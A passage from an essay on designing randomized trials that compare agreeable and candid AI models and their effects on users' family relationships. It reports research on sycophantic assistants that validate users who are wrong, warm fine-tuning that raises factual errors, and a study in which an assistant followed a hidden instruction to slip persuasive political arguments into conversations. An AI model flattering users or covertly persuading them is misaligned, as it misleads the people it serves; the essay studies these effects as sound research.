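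A trial of personalities may have to detect an effect even smaller than this, because two versions of a service usually differ less from each other than either differs from no service. Comparing two altered versions is harder still. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones detectably lowered polarization, and the feed that only promoted constructive posts did not, but the trial could not distinguish the two feeds' effects from each other. A trial that tests an agreeable and a candid assistant against the usual one may face the same difficulty, so it needs enough people to compare those two directly with each other.

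### Starting, switching and how long it lasts

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, discusses why the small effects in deactivation experiments may be weak evidence about whether social media has damaged teenagers' mental health. The experiments typically measure what happens when one person quits for a few weeks after years of use, while the claim about teenagers is about a whole generation joining and staying for years. These differences in the kind of change, its duration and the number of people who make it matter for assistants too.

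Quitting social media does not necessarily undo the effects of joining it. Felton imagines a teenager who has used social media heavily since she was young and has developed a habit of comparing herself with others. Three weeks away may do little to break the habit, even if social media caused it. A trial of quitting and a trial of joining also need different participants, because people who have never used a service cannot quit it.

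Most people who volunteer for a trial of assistants will already have used one. Since ordinary assistants are already fairly agreeable, the agreeable arm would continue much as before, perhaps with somewhat more agreement, while the candid arm would have to adjust. With an arrow between the assistant that people had before the trial and the one they receive in it, the trial estimates

Y(usual → candid) − Y(usual → agreeable).

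For people new to AI, the corresponding effect is

Y(none → candid) − Y(none → agreeable).

Long-standing users could react more or less strongly than newcomers to a change in an assistant's personality. They may have learned to discount flattery, so that losing it makes little difference. Or they may have come to expect support and be hurt by a candid assistant that a newcomer would accept. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, which suggests that a person's history matters. How many minutes a day people used AI made no detectable difference. However, researchers cannot randomly assign the age of an account, and early adopters differ from later ones in other ways.

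A developer considering making an existing product more candid needs to know how the switch would affect people who already use it. A parent choosing a child's first assistant needs to know the effect of starting to use one, which is becoming harder to study because fewer and fewer people have never used AI.

Duration can also change an effect in either direction. In Felton's example, three years away from social media might do more than three weeks to cure Alice's habit of comparing herself with others, or she might enjoy the novelty of quitting and then return to her usual mood. Someone who switches to a candid assistant might dislike it for a month and then come to rely on it, or might welcome its frankness at first and gradually stop asking for its opinion.

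Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a feed. If assistants are similar, a trial of two to four weeks mainly measures the adjustment. Existing trials of feeds cannot settle whether effects build up. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that altered the feeds of 1,256 people on X for ten days. Stray and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues' own trial was much longer and narrowed the gap by 1.5 points, but it also used different feeds and more platforms.

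### One person or everyone

Suppose the woman's sister also has an assistant. If it tells the sister that she was right, she may not apologize, however candid the woman's own assistant is. Researchers call it *interference* when one person's outcome depends on the treatment others receive. A trial that changes the assistant of one person in each family estimates the effect of that change while everyone else keeps what they have. The effect might be different if a developer changed the assistant for all its users.

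Felton describes several ways other people's use of social media can affect someone who has quit, and most have a counterpart with AI assistants. Friends may show that person posts on their phones, and a husband might read his wife a chatbot's verdict on their argument. Moods and ways of thinking can also spread between people. Institutions may adapt too. News outlets may publish more of the negative stories that spread well online, and advice columnists might start imitating the tone people have come to expect from AI.

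Someone who leaves social media may also lose touch with friends who stay. Aral and colleagues estimate that 8% to 24% of a social media platform's value to a user comes from the user's own connections there. This matters less for assistants, because an assistant is useful even if nobody else in the family has one.

To include the other person, we can write Y(*x*; *z*) for the woman's closeness to her sister when she has assistant *x* and her sister has assistant *z*. The effect of changing both assistants then has two parts:

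Y(candid; candid) − Y(agreeable; agreeable)
= [Y(candid; agreeable) − Y(agreeable; agreeable)]
+ [Y(candid; candid) − Y(candid; agreeable)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the woman's assistant while her sister keeps an agreeable one. The second is the effect of then changing the sister's as well. A trial that recruits strangers one at a time provides no information about the second effect, but it comes close to estimating the first, because participants' relatives outside the trial mostly have ordinary, fairly agreeable assistants.

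*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) treats this as a bias and argues that interference generally makes the effects of social media look smaller than they are. Felton's description is more precise. If participants do not affect one another, the trial can correctly estimate the effect of changing one person's assistant. The estimate is wrong only if someone interprets it as the effect of changing everyone's assistant.

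It is unclear whether changing everyone's assistant would have a larger effect per person than changing only some people's. In a family quarrel, one candid assistant may help nearly as much as two if a single apology is enough to end it, but may do almost nothing if both people have to admit some fault.

### Randomizing couples, classes and workplaces

Researchers can estimate the effect of a wider change with *cluster randomization*, which assigns whole groups instead of individuals. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a Facebook feature that changed how viewers could respond to stories, a type of short post. Tests that randomized individual viewers showed no effect on the stories' creators, because each creator received responses from viewers in both arms. When the company randomized clusters of connected users instead, the feature reduced the number of active creators who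 received feedback by 1.2%.

A workplace trial could run into the same problem. If half of a manager's staff had agreeable assistants and half had candid ones, the manager would deal with both, and comparing individuals could not show how the assistants affected her. Randomizing whole teams would solve this.

Couples are the most natural cluster for a study of relationships, because both people in a quarrel are then in the same cluster. There is also some evidence that effects spread mainly between people who are close. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) discusses an experiment that sent messages about voting to 61 million Facebook users. The messages influenced the recipients' close friends, but not their more distant friends.

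Researchers could give both partners a candid assistant in some couples and an agreeable one in others. In the remaining couples, a coin toss would decide which partner gets the candid assistant and which gets the agreeable one. This two-stage design would estimate both bracketed terms in the equation above and show whether one partner's candid assistant helps the other partner, who never talks to it.

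Trials in classes and workplaces would show whether habits such as admitting mistakes spread through a group. But they are poorly suited to studying family life, because most of a student's or employee's closest relationships are outside the group. An employer can choose the assistant on work accounts, but staff may well use a private account to discuss a quarrel with a sister.

Cluster randomization also makes a trial less precise for the same number of people. Members of a group tend to resemble one another, so each additional member adds less information than a stranger would. If *n* people take part in clusters of *m*, and the outcomes of two people in the same cluster have a correlation of *ρ*, the trial is about as precise as one with

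*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

unrelated people. With a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 people in couples are worth about 667 strangers. In teams of 20 with a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 people are worth about 345.

It is also hard to get everyone in a cluster to take part. Felton cites a recent cluster trial of leaving social media, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, which found suggestive evidence that people benefit more when others around them leave too. But only about 33% of the cluster members who weren't main participants complied. With couples, researchers have only one other person to persuade, though couples who both agree to take part may get along better than most.

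### Three trials with one headline

Each of the following trials could appear under the headline "Six-month trial tests how AI affects relationships".

In one trial, researchers recruit 2,000 people who use an ordinary assistant every day and would give it up for $40 a week. Half give up AI for six months and the other half for one day. The trial estimates the effect of losing an ordinary assistant on people willing to do without it.

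Another trial recruits 2,000 daily users who do not know one another. It replaces their usual assistant with an agreeable one for half of them and a candid one for the other half. Their partners, friends and colleagues keep whatever they have. The trial estimates the effect of changing the assistant's personality for one existing user at a time.

The last trial recruits 1,000 couples in which both partners use AI. Both partners get an agreeable assistant in half of the couples and a candid one in the other half. The trial estimates the effect of changing the assistant for both people in a relationship.

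Suppose that exactly the same kind of people took part in all three, and that their average closeness to their partner on a seven-point scale would be as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Participant's assistant | Partner's assistant | Average closeness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usual | 5.4 |
| Usual | Usual | 5.2 |
| Agreeable | Usual | 5.1 |
| Candid | Usual | 5.2 |
| Agreeable | Agreeable | 4.9 |
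| Candid | Candid | 5.4 |

The trial that removes AI would find that people feel 0.2 points closer to their partner without it. The trial of individuals would find that people feel 0.1 points closer to their partner with a candid assistant than with an agreeable one, and the trial of couples would find a difference of 0.5 points. All three results would be correct. Someone choosing an assistant only for herself should use the 0.1-point result, while a developer choosing for all its users should give more weight to the 0.5-point result. Neither could use the 0.2-point result to choose between the two personalities.

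## Building an agreeable and a candid assistant that differ in nothing else

When a trial gives some people an agreeable assistant and others a candid one, researchers can attribute the results to candor only if the two assistants are otherwise alike. If the candid one is also colder, slower or less accurate, any of these differences could explain a change in how a user gets on with her sister. Researchers therefore need a way to set an assistant's personality that lasts through months of use and doesn't change its other qualities.

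### Written instructions, second calls and fine-tuning

The simplest way to build the two assistants is to give each a different *system prompt*, written instructions that the model receives before every conversation and users do not normally see. This works with any model, and the effects can be large. Naveed and Fain tested their four personas on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a different answer. The objective persona ended with the right answer to 81.9% of the questions, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic persona. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test that contained no user opinions, which suggests that the instructions hardly changed what the model knew, only how it responded to pressure.

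Prompts give less control over how strongly an assistant shows a trait. Naveed and Fain wrote a milder and a stronger sycophantic persona, and both validated users in 94.3% of replies. The personas differed more in how often they accepted the user's assumptions (58.8% for the milder one and 71.6% for the stronger).

A prompt is also only text, so what the user writes later can weaken its effect. If the woman asks a candid assistant to be on her side just for tonight, the model has two conflicting instructions, and hers is more recent.

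A second call to the model can correct problems that remain after prompting. In the neutral arm of the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the model drafted a reply without instructions about taking sides, and a second call deleted validating or affirming language. This edit should be harder for users to override than a prompt, because the second call can revise the draft without seeing their requests. But deleting approval cannot add a frank judgment that the draft lacks, so this method suits a neutral assistant better than a candid one.

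An extra call can also come before the reply. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes research in which rewording users' statements as questions reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. The extra call could turn "I was right to walk out" into "Was it right to walk out?" before the main model answers. Both arms should go through the same number of calls, because each call takes time and one assistant would otherwise always reply later than the other.

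*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the desired behavior. A fine-tuned personality does not depend on an instruction that a user can contradict, though users can still ask for a different tone. The main drawback of fine-tuning is that training on one trait can unintentionally change others. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that fine-tuning models to be warmer had larger and more consistent side effects than a system prompt with the same aim.

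### Steering vectors and the override test

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A *steering vector* is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to strengthen or weaken a trait:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*.

Here *h* stands for the original activations, *v* for the steering vector and λ for its strength. A positive λ strengthens the trait, a negative λ weakens it, and at zero the model behaves as usual.

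In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the longest trial to use this method. They varied relationship-seeking, which includes humor, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They then trained *v* so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They trained 32 such vectors on two sizes of Llama, a model from Meta that anyone can download, and kept the one that best combined a strong effect with coherent text.

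Each unit of λ raised relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by another model. Prompts that described equivalent steps in words raised it by 1.83 points in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by only 0.78 in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In a calibration study before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations with the assistant at strengths (λ) from −1.5 to 1.5. The assistant seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its coherence did not detectably decline. On most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, its performance stayed within 2% to 5% of normal between −1 and 1 but worsened at ±1.5. Kirk and colleagues therefore chose five strengths for the trial: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

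They also tested whether users could change an assistant's personality by asking. Partway through a conversation, simulated users asked the assistant to change its style, for example to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool. The steered assistants shifted by less than 0.25 points on the ten-point scale, and the prompted ones by 3.9 to 4.5 points. Llama without steering shifted about as much as the prompted models.

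This matters greatly in a trial that lasts months, because a participant who dislikes criticism has many chances to ask a candid assistant for support instead. If a prompt sets the assistant's personality, the participant can in effect switch to the other arm, and a record of how often they use the assistant would not reveal it. The test used strengths of ±1.5, beyond the range in the trial, so anyone who plans to steer at ±0.5 or ±1 should repeat it at those strengths.

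### Four weeks with a more or less friendly assistant

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults were to talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of the five strengths. They also randomized whether the conversations were about personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the assistant remembered earlier sessions. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the final session. A separate trial gave 1,506 people one conversation and surveyed them again about a month later.

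After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking assistants (λ above zero) 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking assistants and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. A shorter trial would have overestimated how much people prefer a relationship-seeking assistant in the long run. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two kinds of assistant.

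People found the assistant most appealing at a strength of 0.5 and liked it less at 1. A trial that tested only the two extremes could not have found this peak. The peak is also close to what companies sell. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models, and the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28.

Attachment did not fade along with appeal. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, a measure of *separation distress*. This distress averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking assistants, and it rose by about 1.9 points a week across all arms, faster at higher strengths. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the assistant, so it may be due more to the approaching end than to steadily growing attachment. People with relationship-seeking assistants also became 5.8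 points more inclined to seek companionship from AI in the future, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later.

Over the same four weeks, participants felt less and less understood by their assistants, whichever strength they had, whereas participants in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues felt increasingly understood. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but it suggests that attachment may not develop in the same way with every kind of assistant.

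None of this came with better psychological health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding arms differed by 0.00 SD on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over four weeks. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (−0.06 SD). Comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that the policy discussions helped, not that the emotional ones did harm, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomize people between the two trials.

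### Warmth and agreement move together

Kirk and colleagues meant to vary how much an assistant behaves like a friend, but their steering also changed how sycophantic it was. On a standard sycophancy test, the model's score rose from 36.9% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The difference was smaller across the range used in the trial, but participants with a friendlier assistant almost certainly had a more agreeable one too. The trial therefore cannot show whether friendliness or agreeableness made them more attached.

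Steering a model toward sycophancy can also change its tone. In examples from *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model steered toward sycophancy at a moderate strength called a country music fan "sweetheart" and wrote of tears of joy. At the next strength up, it called the fan a "precious angelic being". An agreeable assistant built this way would differ from a candid one in much more than agreement.

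Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how warmth affects a model's accuracy in a controlled experiment published in *Nature* in 2026. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with AI, rewrote the replies to be warmer without changing their content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten pairs. The warm models were on average 7.4 percentage points more likely than the originals to answer factual and medical questions wrongly. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Two models fine-tuned on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth, not the retraining, caused the additional errors.

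The sadness result is a particular problem for a trial about relationships, because people often turn to an assistant when they are upset after a quarrel.

A candid assistant can also seem cold. Naveed and Fain instructed the objective persona to stay respectful, yet on a five-point scale participants rated it 0.78 points lower than the unmodified model on respect and 0.64 points lower on satisfaction. They may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the assistant expressed it, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Over six months, people might stop using a candid assistant only because it was curt.

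### A two-by-two design

Researchers can separate warmth from agreement by varying each independently. Suppose the woman promised to pick up her mother from the hospital, forgot, and shouted at her sister for complaining. Four assistants might reply as follows.

| | Agreeable | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "What an exhausting week you've had. Anyone would have snapped. Your sister should have been kinder." | "What an exhausting week you've had. I do think you owe your sister an apology, because she was counting on you." |
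| Plain | "Your reaction was justified. Your sister should have been kinder." | "You owe your sister an apology. She was counting on you." |

If the sister had been the one who forgot, all four would take the woman's side and only their tone would differ.

Let *WA*, *WC*, *PA* and *PC* be the average outcomes in the warm agreeable, warm candid, plain agreeable and plain candid arms. The effect of candor, averaged over the two tones, is

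½ [(*WC* − *WA*) + (*PC* − *PA*)].

The difference between the two terms in parentheses, called the *interaction*, shows whether candor works better in a warm voice. Suppose the average closeness to family on a seven-point scale were 5.1 for *WA*, 5.4 for *WC*, 5.0 for *PA* and 5.1 for *PC*. Candor would then raise closeness by 0.3 points when the assistant is warm and by 0.1 when it is plain, an average of 0.2. In a trial that compared only a warm agreeable assistant with a plain candid one, both arms would average 5.1 and candor would appear to make no difference.

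A four-arm trial estimates the average effect of candor as precisely as a two-arm trial of the same size, because everyone contributes to the estimate. With 2,000 people, the standard error is about 2/√2000 ≈ 0.045 SD in both designs. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large, so a trial that can detect the effect of candor may still be too small to show whether the effect depends on tone.

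Cheng and colleagues have already varied tone in experiments on personal conflicts. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the replies sounded either warm and human or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how much people thought they were at fault or on their willingness to resolve the conflict, although it moderately affected their moral trust in the model. In a single session, agreement seems to matter more than tone for how people judge a quarrel. Tone could matter more over months if it determines whether people keep asking for advice.

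Researchers can build the four assistants by separating the judgment from the wording. One model call assesses the situation, and a second expresses that assessment warmly or plainly. Both candid assistants then start from the same judgment. This should avoid some of the errors that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found, because their warm models generated both the content of an answer and its phrasing. Researchers would still need to check that the warm rewording does not soften "you owe your sister an apology" into "you might want to talk to her".

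Another way is to use two steering vectors and correct for their side effects. Suppose one unit of the warmth vector raises warmth by 2 points and the rate of agreement by 10 percentage points, while one unit of the agreement vector raises agreement by 20 percentage points and warmth by 0.5 points. To change warmth alone, the two strengths must satisfy

10λ_warmth + 20λ_agreement = 0.

A warmth strength of 1 therefore needs an agreement strength of −0.5. Together they raise warmth by 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 points and leave agreement unchanged. The numbers are invented, and the calculation works only if the effects of the two vectors add up, which researchers would have to test.

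A steering vector that lowers agreement may do so even when the user is right, which would produce a challenging assistant instead of a candid one.

### Why the unmodified assistant is a poor control

The experiment needs a candid assistant as well as an agreeable one. The ordinary product is already agreeable, so comparing it only with an agreeable assistant could miss a harm that both share. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study did not rate either sycophantic persona significantly differently from the unmodified model on respect, satisfaction or trust. When users said they liked a piece of work, the unmodified model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties, against 90.4% for the most sycophantic persona and 65.2% for the objective one.

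*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that such a control can mislead researchers. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers with the help of a chatbot. The effects of an unmodified GPT model were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot told to supply evidence for whatever the participant already believed. Of the participants who instead saw random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share with the unmodified model. Researchers who compared only the two chatbots might have concluded that confirming people's guesses does no harm.

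The ordinary product can also change during a trial. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that OpenAI released an update that changed ChatGPT's default personality, then withdrew it after a backlash over its sycophancy. A control group using ChatGPT at the time would have had one assistant before the update, another while it was live and a third after it was withdrawn.

An arm with an ordinary assistant is still useful to a developer who wants to know what would happen if the product became more candid. This arm needs a fixed version of the model, and it should supplement the agreeable and candid arms, not replace either.

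Researchers can also use existing products to decide how agreeable the agreeable arm should be. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary assistant, and their more sycophantic version was far more sycophantic than models on the market. Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeable assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. An assistant much more flattering than any product would make effects easier to detect, but those effects would come from a kind of assistant few people use.

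### Memory

An assistant used for months will normally remember its users, and this can make it more agreeable. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in daily life for two weeks and sent about 90 messages each. The researchers then compared five models with and without this history. Four became more agreeable with it, and a condensed profile of the user caused the largest increase. Some models agreed more even after text that contained nothing about the user. A candid assistant could therefore become more agreeable over the months while its instructions stayed the same, which would make the experiment's two arms more alike.

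Memory by itself seems to affect users less. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss relationships with an assistant every day for five days, and analyzed the 992 who finished. One group's assistant remembered the earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and the third's had neither. People clearly noticed the personalization (*d* = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the profile), but it did not make them feel closer to the assistant or increase their regret about sharing information. Closeness grew over the five days in all three groups, so without a control group, the effect of repeated conversations would have looked like an effect of memory. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, memory also had few effects, though it made people see the assistant as slightly more of a friend.

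The form of memory can still affect users. At the end of the study, people whose assistant had a survey profile of them were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people whose assistant had no information about them (*d* = 0.29). The agreeable and candid arms should therefore have the same kind of memory, with the same limits and instructions for using it.

The contents of the assistants' memory are harder to equalize. After a user describes a quarrel with her sister, an agreeable assistant might note that the sister is selfish, and a candid one that both sisters had broken promises. If researchers allow such notes, early differences between the assistants can cause later ones, as they might in a commercial product. If researchers store only facts that the user has stated, the personalities stay closer to their original settings, but the trial no longer includes the effect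 of the notes. The definition of the estimand should specify which kind of memory the assistants use.

Akbulut and colleagues also found an unintended difference between their arms. After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to follow the assistant's advice than people in the control group (*d* = −0.35), although the assistant had nothing to remember yet. Only the memory group's system prompt contained instructions on how to personalize replies, and those instructions alone may have changed the advice.

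### Checking that the assistants differ as intended

A *manipulation check* tests whether the arms received assistants that differed in the intended way. It has to include cases in which the user is right, because an assistant that rarely agrees could be either candid or merely contrary.

| Assistant | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
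| Candid | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Challenging | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

The difference in the last column measures how much an assistant's agreement depends on merit, and only the candid assistant scores high. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered for May 2026, applies similar logic to multiple-choice questions by separately randomizing whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the participant.

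Most family quarrels have no known right answer, so researchers can describe the same quarrel once from each side and see whether the assistant clears both narrators of blame. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 pairs of stories. The objective persona cleared both sides in 19.4% of pairs, the unmodified model in 24.6% and the most sycophantic persona in 62.7%. An assistant can pass this test by always blaming the narrator, so researchers also need the check on cases with known answers.

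The checks also need to continue during the trial, because conversations with real users differ from test questions and the assistants' memory builds up. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their assistants beforehand and also had a model grade a sample of the trial's conversations. A model's grades need to be checked against human judgment. Conlon and Schwardmann found that a model's ratings correlated strongly with those of research assistants. The sampled conversations can also reveal unwanted differences between arms in warmth, accuracy or reply length. For example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's warm models wrote 734 characters on average, against 877 for the original models.

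Participants can also rate the assistants, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a validated questionnaire. Their ratings show how an assistant came across, but researchers need the transcripts to see what it did, because people are poor judges of flattery directed at themselves. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports on experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as biased. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people whose assistant had no memory still rated it 13 points more personalized when it was relationship-seeking.

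### When a provider changes or retires the model

Ibrahim and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4o, so ordinary updates could not change the model during the study. The provider could still withdraw that version, and this risk is greater when recruitment and six months of use take up most of a year. Kirk and colleagues avoided this risk by running an open model themselves, but their model was far smaller than the leading ones. Participants used to better assistants may take their problems to those instead.

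Researchers who rely on a commercial model should therefore prepare a replacement before the trial begins. Copying the system prompt to the replacement is not enough. In Kirk and colleagues' comparison, the same written steps had more than twice as much effect on Claude as on GPT-4o. A steering vector can't be reused either, because it is specific to one model's activations.

A better procedure is to send a fixed set of messages, like Conlon and Schwardmann's 60 opening messages, to the old and new versions of each assistant, and adjust the new versions until they match the old ones on agreement, warmth and length. Matching first replies is a reasonable start, because in their experiment the chat narrowed the gap between opposing users less on tasks where the first reply was more supportive. The set should also include long conversations with memory and requests to change personality, where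 a new version is most likely to behave differently.

Any switch to a newer model should happen in both arms on the same day. If the candid arm switched a month before the agreeable arm, the two would differ in capability as well as candor during that month. Switching together keeps the comparison fair, though the result becomes an average over two pairs of assistants, one pair for each model.

If the provider gives enough notice, researchers can randomly choose half of each arm to switch several weeks early. Comparing early and late switchers within an arm shows whether changing models itself has effects, such as distress at losing a familiar assistant. Surveying everyone just before the first switch also provides one set of results from the original pair, in case the replacements turn out to be a poor match.

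## Getting people to use the assigned assistant in daily life

An agreeable or candid assistant can only affect people who use it, and most volunteers will already be used to another one. Researchers can build their own platform and pay people to move to it. They can also use a browser extension to change what people see on the website of the assistant they already use. Or they can run the experiment inside an AI company, which can change the assistant for some of its own users.

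| Delivery | Realism | Control over the assistant | Logging | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' platform | People have to adopt a new product | Full | All use of the platform, none of other assistants | High: software, model fees, pay for regular use |
| Browser extension | People keep their usual product, but only on a computer | Partial | Everything on screen in that browser | Moderate: no model to run, but constant repairs |
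| Inside an AI company | People keep their usual product on every device | Full, if the company agrees | All use of that product | Low for the company, but outsiders need its cooperation |

### Eight weeks on a purpose-built platform

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's politics by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations. Although the trial was about persuasion rather than agreement, it is the best model so far for giving people a new everyday assistant and getting them to keep using it.

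The researchers built a platform with most of the features people expect from ChatGPT, including web search, voice conversations and a phone version. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, and participants could switch to Claude Sonnet 5 for harder tasks. The researchers recruited by emailing 4.97 million people listed in the voter files of California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Voter files are useful for recruitment because they also describe the people who don't join. Of the people who eventually entered the trial, 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of all registered voters in those states.

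Participants who already used AI asked their old assistant to write a "handoff document" describing their preferences, and the platform added it to its own instructions. This makes switching easier, but researchers testing personalities would have to edit the documents. Some might include requests for encouragement or blunt criticism, which would pull the assistant away from its assigned personality. Researchers could keep the facts about the user and delete the requests about tone.

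Everyone then used the platform for four weeks before the main experiment began. This *run-in period* lets habits form before randomization and gives unreliable participants time to leave. Velez and colleagues paid people to complete weekly tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or researching economic data. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. By the end, 3,196 people were still active enough to continue. The other 28% dropped out before random assignment, so their departure could not make the arms of the main experiment differ. But the results apply only to people persistent enough to stay.

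The researchers sorted 3,160 of the remaining participants into 158 blocks of 20 people with similar views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), similar use of the platform and similar trust in it. Within each block, a computer randomly assigned nine people to an assistant that argued against their view of basic income, seven to the unmodified assistant, and four to the unmodified assistant with one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Randomizing within blocks makes the arms nearly identical on the characteristics that define the blocks.

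For the next eight weeks, the persuasive assistant had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, money or taxes. It could then add one or two sentences against the user's view, at most once per conversation. Participants in every arm received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, $2 for each weekly survey and $10 for the endline survey. They averaged about eight conversations a week, so not everyone reached ten despite the payment.

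A participant who completed every task during those eight weeks earned about $56. At the same rates, a 26-week trial would pay about $165 per person, or roughly $520,000 for 3,160 people, before spending on models and staff. Surveying people monthly instead of weekly would cut that total by about a quarter.

### What the hidden arguments achieved

After eight weeks, views on basic income had moved 0.034 SD toward the side the assistant argued (95% confidence interval: about zero to 0.07). The single open conversation moved them 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. In a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the two effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

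Part of the explanation is that basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the persuasive arm to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all arms an economics story in the platform's daily news digest and a list of suggested conversation topics, which brought the share to 60% by the end. Even so, the assistant raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations.

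The arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, against 212 in the open conversation. This may be why more exposure did not help. The researchers had replayed everyone's run-in conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The third with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The estimated effect on people who heard the arguments because of their assignment was 0.068 SD, also far below that of the open conversation.

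Survey timing also widened the gap. People answered minutes after the open conversation, but often weeks after a hidden argument. Among the quarter or so of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 SD. Those people were not randomly selected, so this is only weak evidence that the effect faded.

The persuasive arm used the platform about as much as the others, but its members were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend (both by 0.11 SD). They also rated it as more biased. Payment may have kept them using it anyway. A candid assistant could provoke a similar reaction, and over six months a small difference in willingness could become a difference in use between arms.

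### How a platform differs from the real product

A research platform usually reaches its model through an *application programming interface* (API), the connection companies provide for software developers, and the same model can behave differently there than in the company's own app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, sent identical descriptions of personal conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both their APIs and their apps. The apps were generally more sycophantic, and in the most extreme case the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.6 times as high in the app. One exception was DeepSeek's response when the researchers described the same conflict from each side. It cleared both narrators of blame in 82.3% of cases through the API but in only 43% in the app.

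An "ordinary" assistant on a research platform may therefore be less agreeable than the one participants used before. Researchers who want an agreeable arm that resembles real products should match its agreeableness to that of the apps. Klem and Peters have published software that automatically collects replies from the apps.

A study's platform also competes with well-made commercial products for people's real problems. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a much cheaper site, which offered each participant one continuous text conversation. Its designers chose a small model, GPT-4.1 Mini, so that replies would come about as fast as on ChatGPT's website. Such a site may be enough for a short study, but over six months, participants who have a better assistant on their phones have little reason to use a plainer one to talk through a problem such as a recent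 quarrel.

### Altering an existing product with an extension

With a browser extension, participants don't have to switch to a new assistant. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to feed experiments, explains that an extension can intercept the data a website sends to the browser and change it before it appears, without the company's cooperation. In the six-month trial of social media feeds, Stray and colleagues used an extension to send the top 30 to 50 posts to their own server, which returned the altered feed. The extension also recorded 196 million items that participants saw, and it placed a survey question in their feeds every week.

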